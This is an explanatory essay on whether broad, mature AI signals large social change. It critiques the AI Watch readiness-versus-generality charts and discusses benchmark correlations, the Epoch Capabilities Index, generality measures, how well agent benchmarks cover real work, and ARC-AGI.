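# Whether General and Mature AI Signals Large Change Soon, and How to Tell Transformative Potential from Benchmark Progress

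## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a letter, recognising a face, planning a delivery route or writing a program. Some systems do one job in one setting, while others cope with many jobs in settings that nobody prepared for them. They also differ in maturity, since one system may exist only in a laboratory while another runs in millions of homes. Governments and researchers who try to look ahead want to know whether AI that is both general and mature means large social and economic change is near.

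In *AI Watch* (2020), Fernando Martínez-Plumed and Emilia Gómez of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and José Hernández-Orallo of the Technical University of Valencia rated twelve AI technologies on separate scales for maturity and breadth. They concluded that a high rating on both "should indicate potential short-term or mid-term massive transformative power". In the journal version, *Futures of Artificial Intelligence through Technology Readiness Levels* (2021), they named depth, breadth and timelines as the main open questions about the transformation that people expect from AI.

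### Scores, readiness and breadth

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A high score does not guarantee practical ability, just as someone can get full marks on the theory part of a driving test and still be unable to park. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that many so-called breakthroughs in AI are good results on a particular benchmark, and that such results do not translate directly into something ready for real-world use.

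Maturity is measured by technology readiness level (TRL), a nine-step scale that NASA introduced for space projects and the European Commission later adapted for its research funding. At TRL 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. By TRL 4 the technology works in a laboratory, at TRLs 5 and 6 it works in conditions that resemble real ones, and at TRL 7 a prototype runs in real operation. At TRL 8 the complete system has passed its tests and any certification it needs, and at TRL 9 it has been proven in real operation. A technology can still move back down the scale from TRL 9 if wide use exposes a serious enough flaw.

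The main weakness of the TRL scale is that a rating means little without a stated task. Driverless trains are at TRL 9 on airport shuttle lines, where they carry passengers every day, but the same technology may be far from ready for a general railway network.

The second scale measures the scope of a single technology. Each step on it is a generality level, which includes all the tasks and conditions of the level below. For home cleaning robots, the lowest level is a robot that does one simple task, such as vacuuming a floor. At the next level, a robot handles varied household objects, for instance to fold laundry, and at the highest, a single robot does many different chores. In 2020 the three researchers put the lowest level at TRL 9 and the highest at TRL 1. They plotted each technology on a chart of readiness against generality, with broad and mature technologies at the top right.

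Economists have an older, similar-sounding term, "general-purpose technology", for a technology that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. It lit homes and drove motors, and inventors used it to create the telephone and much else.

### The argument in steps

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues do not number their premises, and the reasoning is spread over several chapters. In order, it runs roughly like this:

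1. A technology transforms society only if it becomes mainstream or reaches critical parts of society, and it cannot do that before TRL 9.
2. The broader a technology is, the more of life it touches and the better it repays investment.
3. Readiness and generality, as the two scales define them, capture what matters about a technology's power to change things.
4. Some AI technologies stand high on both scales, or soon will.
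5. People and firms take up technologies of this kind in the short or middle term.
6. So these technologies should bring massive change in the short or middle term.

The case for breadth is partly commercial. A small gain across many devices usually earns more than a large gain in a few, so a technology that works in many domains gives a better return on research. The example given is the mobile phone, which was already widespread when it could only make calls and send texts, but had a huge transformative effect once it could run apps.

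The claim is explicitly conditional on the two scales being right, since the sentence stating it begins "If the dimensions are right". The 2020 text names speech recognition, facial recognition, text recognition and self-driving cars as technologies that qualify. A second edition by Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, repeats the claim almost word for word but without naming the four technologies.

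Quick uptake has the least support. The three researchers cite a theory of "hyper adoption", which holds that people now take up new technology much faster than they used to. As examples, they say electricity took 70 years to reach mass adoption and the Internet took 20. They add that the trend may stop, because many populations are ageing and older people are more reluctant to adopt new things. A theory and two examples are weak evidence for a timetable, and the passage that makes the claim gives no number of years for "short-term" or "mid-term".

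This argument makes two kinds of claim that are easy to confuse. The first is that reaching TRL 9 is necessary for transformation. This is fairly safe, at least for change that comes through everyday use, because a technology that nobody can rely on will not reorganise much. It supports negative forecasts, such as that a technology whose broad version is still at TRL 3 will probably not have large effects soon.

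The other statement is a prediction that a technology will bring large change soon because it is broad and ready. This does not follow from the necessary condition. The robot vacuum cleaner reached TRL 9 and, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues remark, has not transformed society. They attribute this to its lack of breadth: "Only reaching the top right corner will generate really transformative technology". But "only" makes breadth a second necessary condition, and meeting both conditions does not guarantee transformation. Their description of a pencil as both general and ready as a writing device provides a counterexample, since nobody expects pencils to cause an upheaval in the next ten years. To signal coming change, a broad, mature technology must at least also be new, and better or cheaper than what people already use.

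The claim is worth testing in its stronger sense, that breadth and readiness together make large change likely and fairly soon, because the three researchers offer their charts as an aid to short-term and mid-term forecasting. The word "potential" also allows a weaker reading, that breadth and readiness merely make large change possible, but hardly anyone would dispute that, and no observation could count against it.

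### How large a change counts as transformative

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues use "generality" for a technology's range of uses and "transformative" for its effect on society. Other writers call AI "general-purpose" to mean that it can radically change society or the economy, as electricity and the automobile did. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues separate the two ideas because a technology that changes society does not necessarily have many uses. Cars mostly move people and goods, yet they rearranged cities, and some AI technologies are also very specific. The distinction also keeps the argument from being circular. If "general-purpose" already meant "changes the whole economy", the statement that general-purpose AI will change the economy would be true by definition and would predict nothing.

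The EU AI Act has since added another sense of "general-purpose". It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, including Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2025) describes how regulators could test for this using scores in four areas of ability, such as quantitative and logical reasoning. The legal definition concerns what a model can do, so a model with hardly any users could meet it, whereas a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense must have spread.

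"Transformative" has been used for changes of very different sizes. In *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky defined transformative AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Others have used the word for AI's effects on ordinary business. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) defines transformative change as practically irreversible change, which can vary in breadth (how many aspects of life it affects) and extremity (its magnitude). The paper's first version distinguished two levels of transformative AI, and a later revision distinguishes three.

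| Level | Change that the AI could bring | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain or sector, such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare |
| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Change of the same breadth, extreme enough to alter radically the measures of human progress and well-being, or to reverse trends that seemed irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

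The 2020 claim refers to the bottom row. In a footnote to the remark about the top right corner, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues define "really transformative" as the radical kind, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. But directly after that remark, they describe a robot that could do all the cleaning in a home, which would affect millions of jobs and the way people organise and decorate their houses. That would be a big change, but much smaller than a second industrial revolution, and the same is true of text recognition.

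This confusion about the size of the change is common. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter Karnofsky's definition imagine far too small a change, in part because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a lesser one. To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition after the first industrial revolution changed these measures much more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

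The strength of the inference depends on how large a change "transformative" means. If it means a change like the industrial revolution, a mature speech recogniser is no evidence that one is coming. If it means a lasting change in one sector, the claim is much easier to believe, but a technology hardly needs broad uses to cause such a change, as nuclear weapons show. The middle level is the fairest one for testing the claim, because it requires the broad effects that generality is supposed to produce, and single technologies have reached it before. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has produced radical change alone; clusters of technologies seem to have done so, together with other social factors.

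### The caveats

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues hedge the prediction heavily, starting with cost. A technology can be ready before its potential users can afford to deploy it. The costs include data, expert knowledge, human oversight, computing and development time, as well as research spending. Self-driving cars, for example, can navigate with radar or with cheap cameras. Cameras may have the advantage if the technology is to reach the inexpensive cars that most people own, regardless of radar's merits.

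Adoption also depends on whether people keep using a product once they have it. A device can sell widely and be abandoned soon afterwards, when the novelty wears off. Companies sometimes release a product before it is ready, to secure a position in the market, and customers may turn against the whole idea. Clippy, for example, the animated paperclip that offered help in Microsoft's Office programs, left many users with an aversion to software assistants in general. A rise in wages can also speed up the switch from human labour to machines, and a fall can slow it down.

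They write that "technological readiness does not mean technological success", and they leave success, which they consider harder to estimate, for a separate analysis. They also exclude deployment costs, labour markets, economic benefits, regulatory delays and social acceptance from their study. That limit is reasonable for a method of rating technologies, but it leaves a serious gap in a forecast, because the excluded factors decide whether and when anybody adopts a ready technology.

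The paper is somewhat inconsistent about cost. Its introduction lists affordable deployment as one of the conditions for AI to be ready at all, but a page later the paper sets deployment cost aside. If readiness includes affordability, a ready technology is closer to adoption, but a TRL is much harder to assign because the price of computing and the wage it competes with change from year to year.

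### From a score to a changed society

Inferring a transformed society from a test result involves six stages: score, general ability, usable work, adoption, output, and transformation. The inference can fail between any stage and the next.

A benchmark score may overstate a system's general ability. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues imagine a face recognition system that scores 70%, with most of its errors on one kind of image, such as noisy pictures. The system might be useful for some purposes but still lack the generality that the benchmark seemed to test. They would want a threshold nearer 99% before inferring a technology readiness level (TRL) from a score. Even a system with general ability may not be able to do a real job, which comes with conditions that a test leaves out. They accept that some systems may be so specialised to a benchmark that they would never get from TRL 7 to TRL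 9.

Costs and aversions can keep people from adopting a system that does usable work. Adoption may not raise output either, if people seldom use the system they bought or if it speeds up a task that wasn't limiting output. Higher output alone also doesn't amount to transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone treat a pervasive rise in productivity as a key indicator of their middle level, but they define that level by change that people could not practically undo.

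## How readiness and generality are charted

Each readiness-vs-generality chart covers a single technology. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues divided AI into seven fields, including perception, planning and robotics, and chose one or two technologies from each. They added virtual assistants, which draw on several fields. They based their choices on their own experience and sometimes on how much research a technology attracts, so the twelve charts are illustrations rather than a survey of AI.

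The next step is to define the generality levels. No standard scale exists, so the levels are based on how each technology developed and what people came to expect of it. At each higher level, a system can usually handle a wider range of situations and work under a wider range of conditions, such as noise or poor light. For speech recognition, differences in situation alone include the size of the vocabulary and the number of languages. The method combines all of these differences into one ranking.

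For each level, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then looked for evidence in research papers and commercial products, and assigned a TRL using a checklist adapted from US Air Force Research Laboratory tools. They rated the best system anyone had in 2020, because rivals copy digital technology quickly. Sixteen specialists reviewed the ratings, and where the evidence was patchy or opinions differed, the chart shows a range. The paper calls this panel independent, but fourteen of the sixteen worked at the European Commission or the Technical University of Valencia, as the three researchers did. The researchers say that a wider group, using a formal method for reaching consensus, would give more reliable estimates. Finally, they plotted the ratings and joined them with a line.

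### Why the levels are nested

The levels are nested, so a system reaches a wider level only if it can do everything in the narrower one and more. This prevents a collection of narrow products from being counted as a general one. If the chart listed separate robots for washing windows, mowing the lawn and cleaning the pool, all of them could reach TRL 9 without anyone having built a machine that can handle a new chore. Nesting also puts the levels in a single order, which a chart needs for its horizontal axis.

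The generality axis also guards against a bad incentive. Research funders often ask for a particular TRL, and a team can reach it by solving a simplified version of the problem in a domain picked because the technique works there. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that such a result may not carry over to other domains, which the TRL alone would not show.

Because the levels of generality are nested, the narrow level must be at least as ready as the wide one. A robot that reliably does every household chore, for example, also vacuums reliably. The curve can therefore never rise from left to right, though the paper doesn't spell this out. It presents the fact that narrow abilities reach high TRLs while general ones do not as a finding from the charts, but the method builds in that direction. The charts can only show where readiness falls, and by how much.

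### Cleaning robots and virtual assistants

The middle level for home cleaning robots, between the robot vacuum cleaner (TRL 9) and the all-round household robot (TRL 1), received a TRL of 3. The rating is based on laboratory prototypes that folded laundry or ironed clothes. No working prototype could yet make a bed or clean a bathroom.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues credit the robot vacuum cleaner with creating an industry and a customer base, which should fund research into the harder levels. But they also describe a market in which, in 2020, companies were competing to add video calls and voice control to robots that still could not pick anything up. A mature narrow product can fund the next step, but it can also keep an industry busy improving that product.

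The chart for virtual assistants, such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa, has three levels as well.

| Level | What the assistant can do | TRL in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer set kinds of written query in one domain, such as ticket sales, from templates | 9 |
| 2 | Answer freely worded questions, spoken or written, in many domains, composing each answer | 7 to 9 |
| 3 | Converse on any topic, learn the user's routines and anticipate requests | 1 to 3 |

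For this technology alone, they also drew curves for 2000 and 2010. In 2000, the steep drop came after level 1. Researchers had demonstrated programs that answered questions on one narrow subject, such as the Unix operating system, but these projects never got past TRL 7. Level 2 assistants were at TRL 1 to 3, and most of the relevant work was on recognising speech.

By 2010, level 2 had risen to TRL 3 to 7, though nobody was selling such an assistant yet. Google had launched a voice search in 2002 and collected data from billions of searches, and IBM had prototypes of Watson, the question-answering system that later succeeded on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Siri arrived on the iPhone that year, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon soon followed with their own assistants. By 2020, the steep drop in readiness came after level 2, with level 3 still at TRL 1 to 3. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues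 left all three ratings unchanged in the 2022 edition.

They argue that a series of whole curves records progress better than any one level, because expectations grow along with the technology. Someone who tracked only smartphone ownership would have concluded that progress stopped once nearly everyone had one, although people kept finding new uses for their phones. This is a good reason to draw several curves, but the earlier ones are reconstructions, made in 2020 by people who knew which research had led to Siri. A forecaster in 2000 would not have known which projects to count.

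### Steep and flat curves

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues infer that a technology needs new fundamental research to become more general if its curve starts high and then falls steeply. They consider flat curves at middling TRLs more promising, because they infer that the basic ideas exist and that safety, usability or public expectations are holding the product back. Their flat group consists of recommender systems, facial recognition, transport scheduling and self-driving cars. The steep group includes home cleaning robots, text recognition, and expert systems, which reason from rules that specialists supply.

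A flat curve can also be a bad sign if no level of generality has reached TRL 9, because there may be no industry yet to pay for further work. Self-driving cars avoided this problem because rich carmakers already existed.

The preference for flat curves rests on a comparison with benchmarks. Going from 70% to 80% on a benchmark is usually a matter of time, they write, while going from TRL 1 to TRL 7 often takes more than incremental research. When a benchmark score rises by ten points, the task, the data and the scoring rule stay the same, and researchers are improving a system that already works. At TRL 1, only the principles exist. Somebody has to turn them into components, get the components to work together, and then run a prototype in real operation, where no test designer has chosen the conditions. Any of these steps can fail for reasons that no benchmark score would have shown.

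This is sound as a rule of thumb, but their own examples show that it is a poor guide to timing. They put native-level speech recognition in any setting at TRL 1 to 3, yet they expected larger datasets and models to solve part of that problem, such as noise and accents, in the short or medium term. They report that Google took less than a year to turn BERT, a language model, from a new technique into a working part of its search engine. Although the assistants' curve drops steeply after level 2, they suggest that level 3 "may be changing rapidly" because of heavy investment. If money and data can close a gap of that size quickly, a steep drop doesn't mean that the more general version is far off.

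A more basic problem with reading the shapes is that both axes are ordinal, so they rank levels without measuring the distances between them. TRL 6 is above TRL 5, but moving from 5 to 6 may take far more or far less work than moving from 8 to 9, and the gap between two generality levels has no defined size. A slope is a ratio of distances, so "steep" has no exact meaning here. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concede in a footnote that a grid would be more accurate than a plot and that points along the connecting lines may mean nothing.

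The curve's shape also depends on how finely someone divides the levels. The cleaning robots are rated TRL 9, 3 and 1. If we add a level after the first, for a robot that vacuums and also picks up a few familiar toys, and rate it TRL 6, the drop of six becomes two drops of three. The curve then looks more promising, though no robot has improved. The three researchers accept that splitting a level can flatten the curve, but they find it useful because an intermediate level can give researchers an achievable goal.

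The chart for self-driving cars uses six levels from the US road safety regulator. The first is a car with no automation, and in the next two the car assists a driver who stays in charge. All three are at TRL 9, so half the chart is flat before the car does any real driving by itself. The levels also rank how much the driver has to do, not how many roads and situations the car can manage.

Facial recognition and virtual assistants both received TRL 9, 7 to 9, and 1 to 3 on their three levels, but Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list facial recognition among the flat curves and describe the assistants' curve as steep. I would not put much weight on a forecasting rule under which the same ratings can count as either flat or steep.

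### From benchmark scores to readiness levels

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues sketch how benchmarks could make the ratings less dependent on opinion. The rating depends first on how closely the test resembles real use. Atari video games are simulated environments, so they can support TRL 5 if researchers test only some components of a system, or TRL 6 if they test a complete autonomous one. Benchmarks for self-driving cars count as operational testing, which corresponds to TRL 7. Some contests on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model, can support TRL 8 because they use real cases and a winning model could go straight into use.

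Under this scheme, the type of benchmark limits the TRL that any score can support, so even a perfect record on Atari games would be evidence for TRL 6 at most. The Kaggle rating looks too high, because TRL 8 requires a complete system with any certification it needs, and a winning model is usually only one part of one.

The score must then reach about 99%, which guards against a system that fails on one whole kind of case, such as the noisy pictures in the face recognition example. If those pictures make up 30% of the test, a system that scores 99% can be wrong on at most one in thirty of them. In general, the error rate on one kind of case can be no higher than the overall error rate divided by that kind's share of the test. The threshold gives no such protection for rare cases, because a system can score 99% and still fail on every example of a kind that makes up 1% of the test. It also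 gives none for conditions that the test leaves out.

A single threshold doesn't suit every use. In their chapter on text recognition, the three researchers rate the reading of structured documents at TRL 9 and cite accuracy of around 95% for handwritten postal addresses. Postal services used the technology even though that accuracy would fail a 99% rule. In 2020 the researchers left a systematic mapping of benchmarks to TRLs for future work, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues did so again in 2022.

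### Comparing one chart with another

Each chart measures generality against the most ambitious version of one technology, so two technologies that both count as broad and mature can differ greatly in how much change they would bring. Text recognition and virtual assistants would both sit in the top right corner if they reached TRL 9 at their top levels of generality. For text recognition, the top level is deciphering ancient or badly damaged writing that only specialists can read, or that nobody can. A system that did this reliably would be useful to historians and archivists. A virtual assistant at its top level could hold a professional conversation on any subject, which would matter in most offices.

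A higher level doesn't always include the abilities of the level below it, either. The evidence for the second level of cleaning robots includes laundry-folding machines, which can't vacuum a floor. For programs that learn a task from demonstrations, the second level gets TRL 9 largely because of Flash Fill, a Microsoft Excel feature that works out a formula from a few examples. The level below rests on programs that learn video games from recorded play, which Flash Fill doesn't do. Because each level takes the rating of its best example, one narrow product can make a whole level look mature.

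The charts also don't match the forecast drawn from them. Of the four technologies the forecast names, text recognition stood at TRL 2 to 6 at its highest level of generality, and speech recognition, facial recognition and self-driving cars stood at TRL 1 to 3. None of the four was therefore in the top right corner in 2020, by the method's own ratings. They had high readiness only at narrow or middling levels of generality, and some of these ratings are uncertain. For free-form handwritten characters, the main text gives TRL 9, but the caption under the chart gives 5 to 9.

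### Automating the ratings

Panels of experts are slow and don't always agree, so several groups have tried to automate the work. Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026), in *RAIL*, describe a classifier that assigns an AI project a level from 1 to 9 based on a written description. It has no generality axis and rates each project at the scope claimed in its description, so a project whose claims go beyond its evidence gets a lower level.

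One language model judges the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each check one dimension: how well the project defines its task, whether the data exist, their quality, whether using them is legal, whether the project has captured the expert knowledge it needs, and how well its developers have tested the algorithm. An ordinary program then takes the minimum:

level = min(*E*, *C*₁, …, *C*₆, *R*)

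*E* is the level that the evidence supports. Each *C* is the cap for one dimension, which is 9 if the description reports no problem in that dimension and 6 or 4 if it does. *R* is 7 for a project in a regulated field without certification, and 9 otherwise. A language model then reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it. For example, a thesis on detecting tomatoes had evidence for level 5 but reported that some classes were over-represented in its validation data. This capped data quality at 4, so the thesis received a 4.

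The minimum rule comes from Eljasik-Swoboda, Rathgeber and Hasenauer (2019), who argued in *Assessing Technology Readiness for Artificial Intelligence* that the standard levels suit physical goods but fall short for products built on data. The rule makes sense when one failing is enough to stop a project, such as when a system is highly accurate but using its data is illegal. But the result depends heavily on which dimensions are included. Vasquez and colleagues cite case studies of another multidimensional scale, designed for national security, in which commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored as low as 1.

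RAIL's accuracy hasn't been measured, because there were no expert ratings to compare it with. Vasquez and colleagues ran it on ten graduate theses from one institution, using a single language model. The levels RAIL assigned averaged 4.5. When the same model applied the 2020 rubric in one pass, the average was 6.2, and six of the ten theses received TRL 7, a prototype in real operation. One of those six had reconstructed a single object with a stereo camera. Graduate theses rarely get as far as real operation, so the lower ratings are more believable. This is a reason to be cautious about using a language model to apply the 2020 rubric, but it doesn't show that human experts inflate their ratings in the same way.

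The closest thing to an accuracy figure comes from an earlier language-model assistant that Betancourt and colleagues built in 2025 for the ordinary TRL scale. According to Vasquez and colleagues, it matched the experts exactly on four of eight prototypes and came within one level on three more. A one-level error may be tolerable in the middle of the scale, but at the top it can mean confusing a system that has passed its tests with one that has been proven in use.

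## Whether high scores on many tests show general ability

In 2020, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had to judge breadth by hand, because the technologies they rated had no tests in common. A speech recogniser can't take a route planner's test. Today a single language model can take tests in mathematics, programming, law and medicine, so researchers can try to infer its breadth from its scores. We often make this kind of inference about people. A lawyer who has passed the bar exam can usually also calm an angry client or notice a missing page, though the exam tests neither. We know from long experience which abilities go together in people, but researchers still have to find out which go together in AI.

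### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated the rank correlation between models' results on each pair of 17 benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if both tests put the models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The median was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. (Epoch AI gives 15 benchmarks in one passage and swaps the last two figures there, but its conclusion only makes sense in this order.) A model's rank in coding therefore predicts its rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would.

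The figures may overstate the agreement between benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common, and the models often came from very different years. For example, results for the length of task that a model can complete range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank the newer model higher. Similarly, height and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren because both increase with age, but this doesn't show that taller children have more talent for language. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks might disagree more about models released close together.

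Epoch AI uses the agreement between tests to place models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, predicts a model's score on a benchmark from three numbers:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

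For example, the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, and 1/(1 + *e*^−0.97) is about 0.72, so the formula predicts a score of 72%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the formula predicts that GPT-5 will score 59%. A model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML.

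A statistical procedure sets these numbers by finding the values that best fit all the known scores at once, so a benchmark is rated difficult if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. This allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. It doesn't show whether ability has a single dimension, because the formula allows each model only one number. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

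### Why a common factor is weak evidence of breadth

If a model's results on ten benchmarks predict its result on the eleventh, the eleventh adds little new evidence of breadth. Forty-one good scores are therefore weaker evidence of breadth than they seem. They could still all come from one broad ability, in which case the model should also do well on untested tasks, but there are other explanations.

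Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves open why Epoch's own index works. One possible explanation is shared training effort. AI companies might be collecting training data for each field separately and making sure that every release improves in all of them, so that scores rise together with no deeper cause. This hardly matters to someone who uses a model in one of those fields, since the model works either way. It matters a great deal in a field that no company has worked on, because separately trained skills would not carry over to it as a broad ability would.

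Testing models on tasks they probably didn't train for can distinguish these explanations. Models have improved even on Epoch AI's benchmark of puzzles from a game that it keeps secret. On MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild large software packages from scratch, they do nearly as well in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Both results suggest that abilities carry over, at least between similar tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI is less sure how far they carry over to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

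Scores may also be correlated across tests because the tests are too alike. Epoch AI sorted its benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". Most of these tests reward similar careful problem-solving, so correlated scores don't show how well the same models would handle a negotiation.

A more basic problem is that a correlation compares models with one another and doesn't measure how good any of them is. Suppose every model scores between 80% and 95% in mathematics and between 5% and 20% in legal drafting, with the models in the same order on both. The rank correlation is perfect, but none of the models is general, because they all do badly at legal drafting.

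Psychologists have the same difficulty with the *g* factor, the common factor behind human scores on different mental tests. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that *g* describes how scores vary across a population, not how general any one person is.

### Measuring the generality of one system

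Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that doesn't require data from a population. They call a system fully general if it solves all tasks up to some level of difficulty, however low. This separates generality from capability, so an assistant with modest abilities that reliably does every simple task is more general than a brilliant specialist. The idea is close to the nested levels in the 2020 charts, which Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed also helped create.

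To calculate the measure, they plot a system's success rate, ψ(*h*), against task difficulty, *h*. Capability, Ψ, is the area under the curve. Another quantity, *M*, is the area under *h* × ψ(*h*), which gives more weight to success on difficult tasks. From these they get the spread, and generality is one divided by the spread:

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²)

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. System A solves every task up to difficulty 6 and none above it. System B solves 60% of the tasks at every difficulty. Both have a capability of 6, and both would score 60% on a test with equally many tasks at each difficulty. For A, *M* is 18, so the spread is √(36 − 36) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For B, *M* is 30, so the spread is √(60 − 36), or about 4.9, and its generality is about 0.2. B can do some of the hardest tasks but fails 40% of the easiest, perhaps because it can't do some kinds of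 task at all.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found systems like B when they compared how well 48 people and 12 computer programs could continue series of letters. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series built on such progressions but failed simple ones that followed a different pattern. In a maze test with 496 participants, no common factor explained more than 12.3% of the variation in scores, yet some individuals were very general. So the strength of the common factor in a group doesn't establish whether any one test-taker is general.

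This measure uses the right criterion for judging whether a technology is ready for broad use. If a system is general up to a known difficulty, people can safely give it any easier task. Otherwise, somebody has to check even its simple work.

Its weakness is that it depends on a measure of difficulty, and there is no agreed measure for language models. The paper allows researchers to derive difficulty from the task itself or from how many test-takers solve it. The amount of computation needed to produce a letter series works well as a measure, but it is much less obvious what to count for contracts or medical advice. A model with uneven abilities will look specialised if researchers rate tasks by how hard people find them. The same model will look more general if they rate tasks by how many models fail, because the tasks that models typically fail then count as hard. Human difficulty seems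 the better choice for judging which human work AI could take over, since people use it to decide what to delegate.

### How much human work the tests cover

Neither a correlation nor a generality score measures performance on work that no test includes. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) measured how much work that is in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford team collected 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, for agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in a series of steps, for instance by operating a web browser.

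The team compared these tasks with O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and what people do in them. They built one classification by occupation, with 23 job families at the top, and another by skill, with 41 work activities at its finest level. GPT-5, a language model, then matched each task to occupations and skills. To save money, the team drew tasks from the large benchmarks in batches of five and stopped when new batches added almost nothing, which left 10,288 tasks. Two people checked a sample of 90, and their agreement with the model was around 90%.

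Together, the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the classification by occupation and 85.4% of the classification by skill. The first figure appears to be the share of job families covered (13 of 23), rather than the share of all work activities, because every occupation figure in the paper's list of benchmarks is a multiple of 1/23. If so, a family with a handful of matching tasks counts the same as one with thousands.

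The tasks are distributed very unevenly. Most of the effort goes into computing and mathematics, a field that Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and law for 0.3%, although they estimate that 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Among skills, getting information and working with computers dominate, while dealing with other people hardly appears. Wang and colleagues think convenience explains much of this, because researchers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. If so, the gaps tend to be in work where instructions are vague and success is a matter of judgement, and good scores elsewhere are least informative about such work.

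Even the range of skills that benchmarks cover is uncertain, because it depends on what counts as a match between a benchmark and a skill. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 work activities and finds that they cover only 24, leaving out physical and managerial activities. Some of those matches are also loose. The benchmarks listed under "Assisting and Caring for Others" include MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, and one of only two listed under "Developing Objectives and Strategies" is a bar exam.

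A high score for a whole occupation can also reflect only a small part of the job. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), leading models scored 0.88 out of 1 on 114 items for economists, but those items covered only two of the ten work activities that the benchmark's creators considered relevant to the job. The score is good evidence about those two activities, but it doesn't show how well models do the other eight. If models have a broad underlying ability, they may already do well in fields that nobody has tested.

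### ARC-AGI, a test built to resist preparation

A test can try to measure how well a system copes with something new instead of covering more kinds of work. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from what it has seen (quoted in *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence*, 2021). By this standard, a high score is strong evidence of intelligence if the task is unfamiliar, but not if the system has had years of practice.

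The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the test-taker must work out from a few examples and then apply. Official scores come from puzzles that the organisers don't publish, so nobody can memorise the answers. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2 without training.

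Hidden puzzles stop people from memorising answers, but developers can still practise the format. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both puzzle versions but only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, as the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Very little of what the model had learned for the puzzles carried over. Small specialised systems without general ability can also do fairly well. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

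ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the rules, work out the goal and reach it. The score partly depends on how many actions the player needs compared with ordinary people, so a score of 70% doesn't mean a model completed 70% of the games. People can solve all the games. In March, leading AI models scored under 1%.

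By autumn, scores were far higher but depended heavily on the setup. ARC Prize reports results for two setups. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model must select which notes to carry forward. The adapted one uses the provider's own tools, which preserve the model's internal reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

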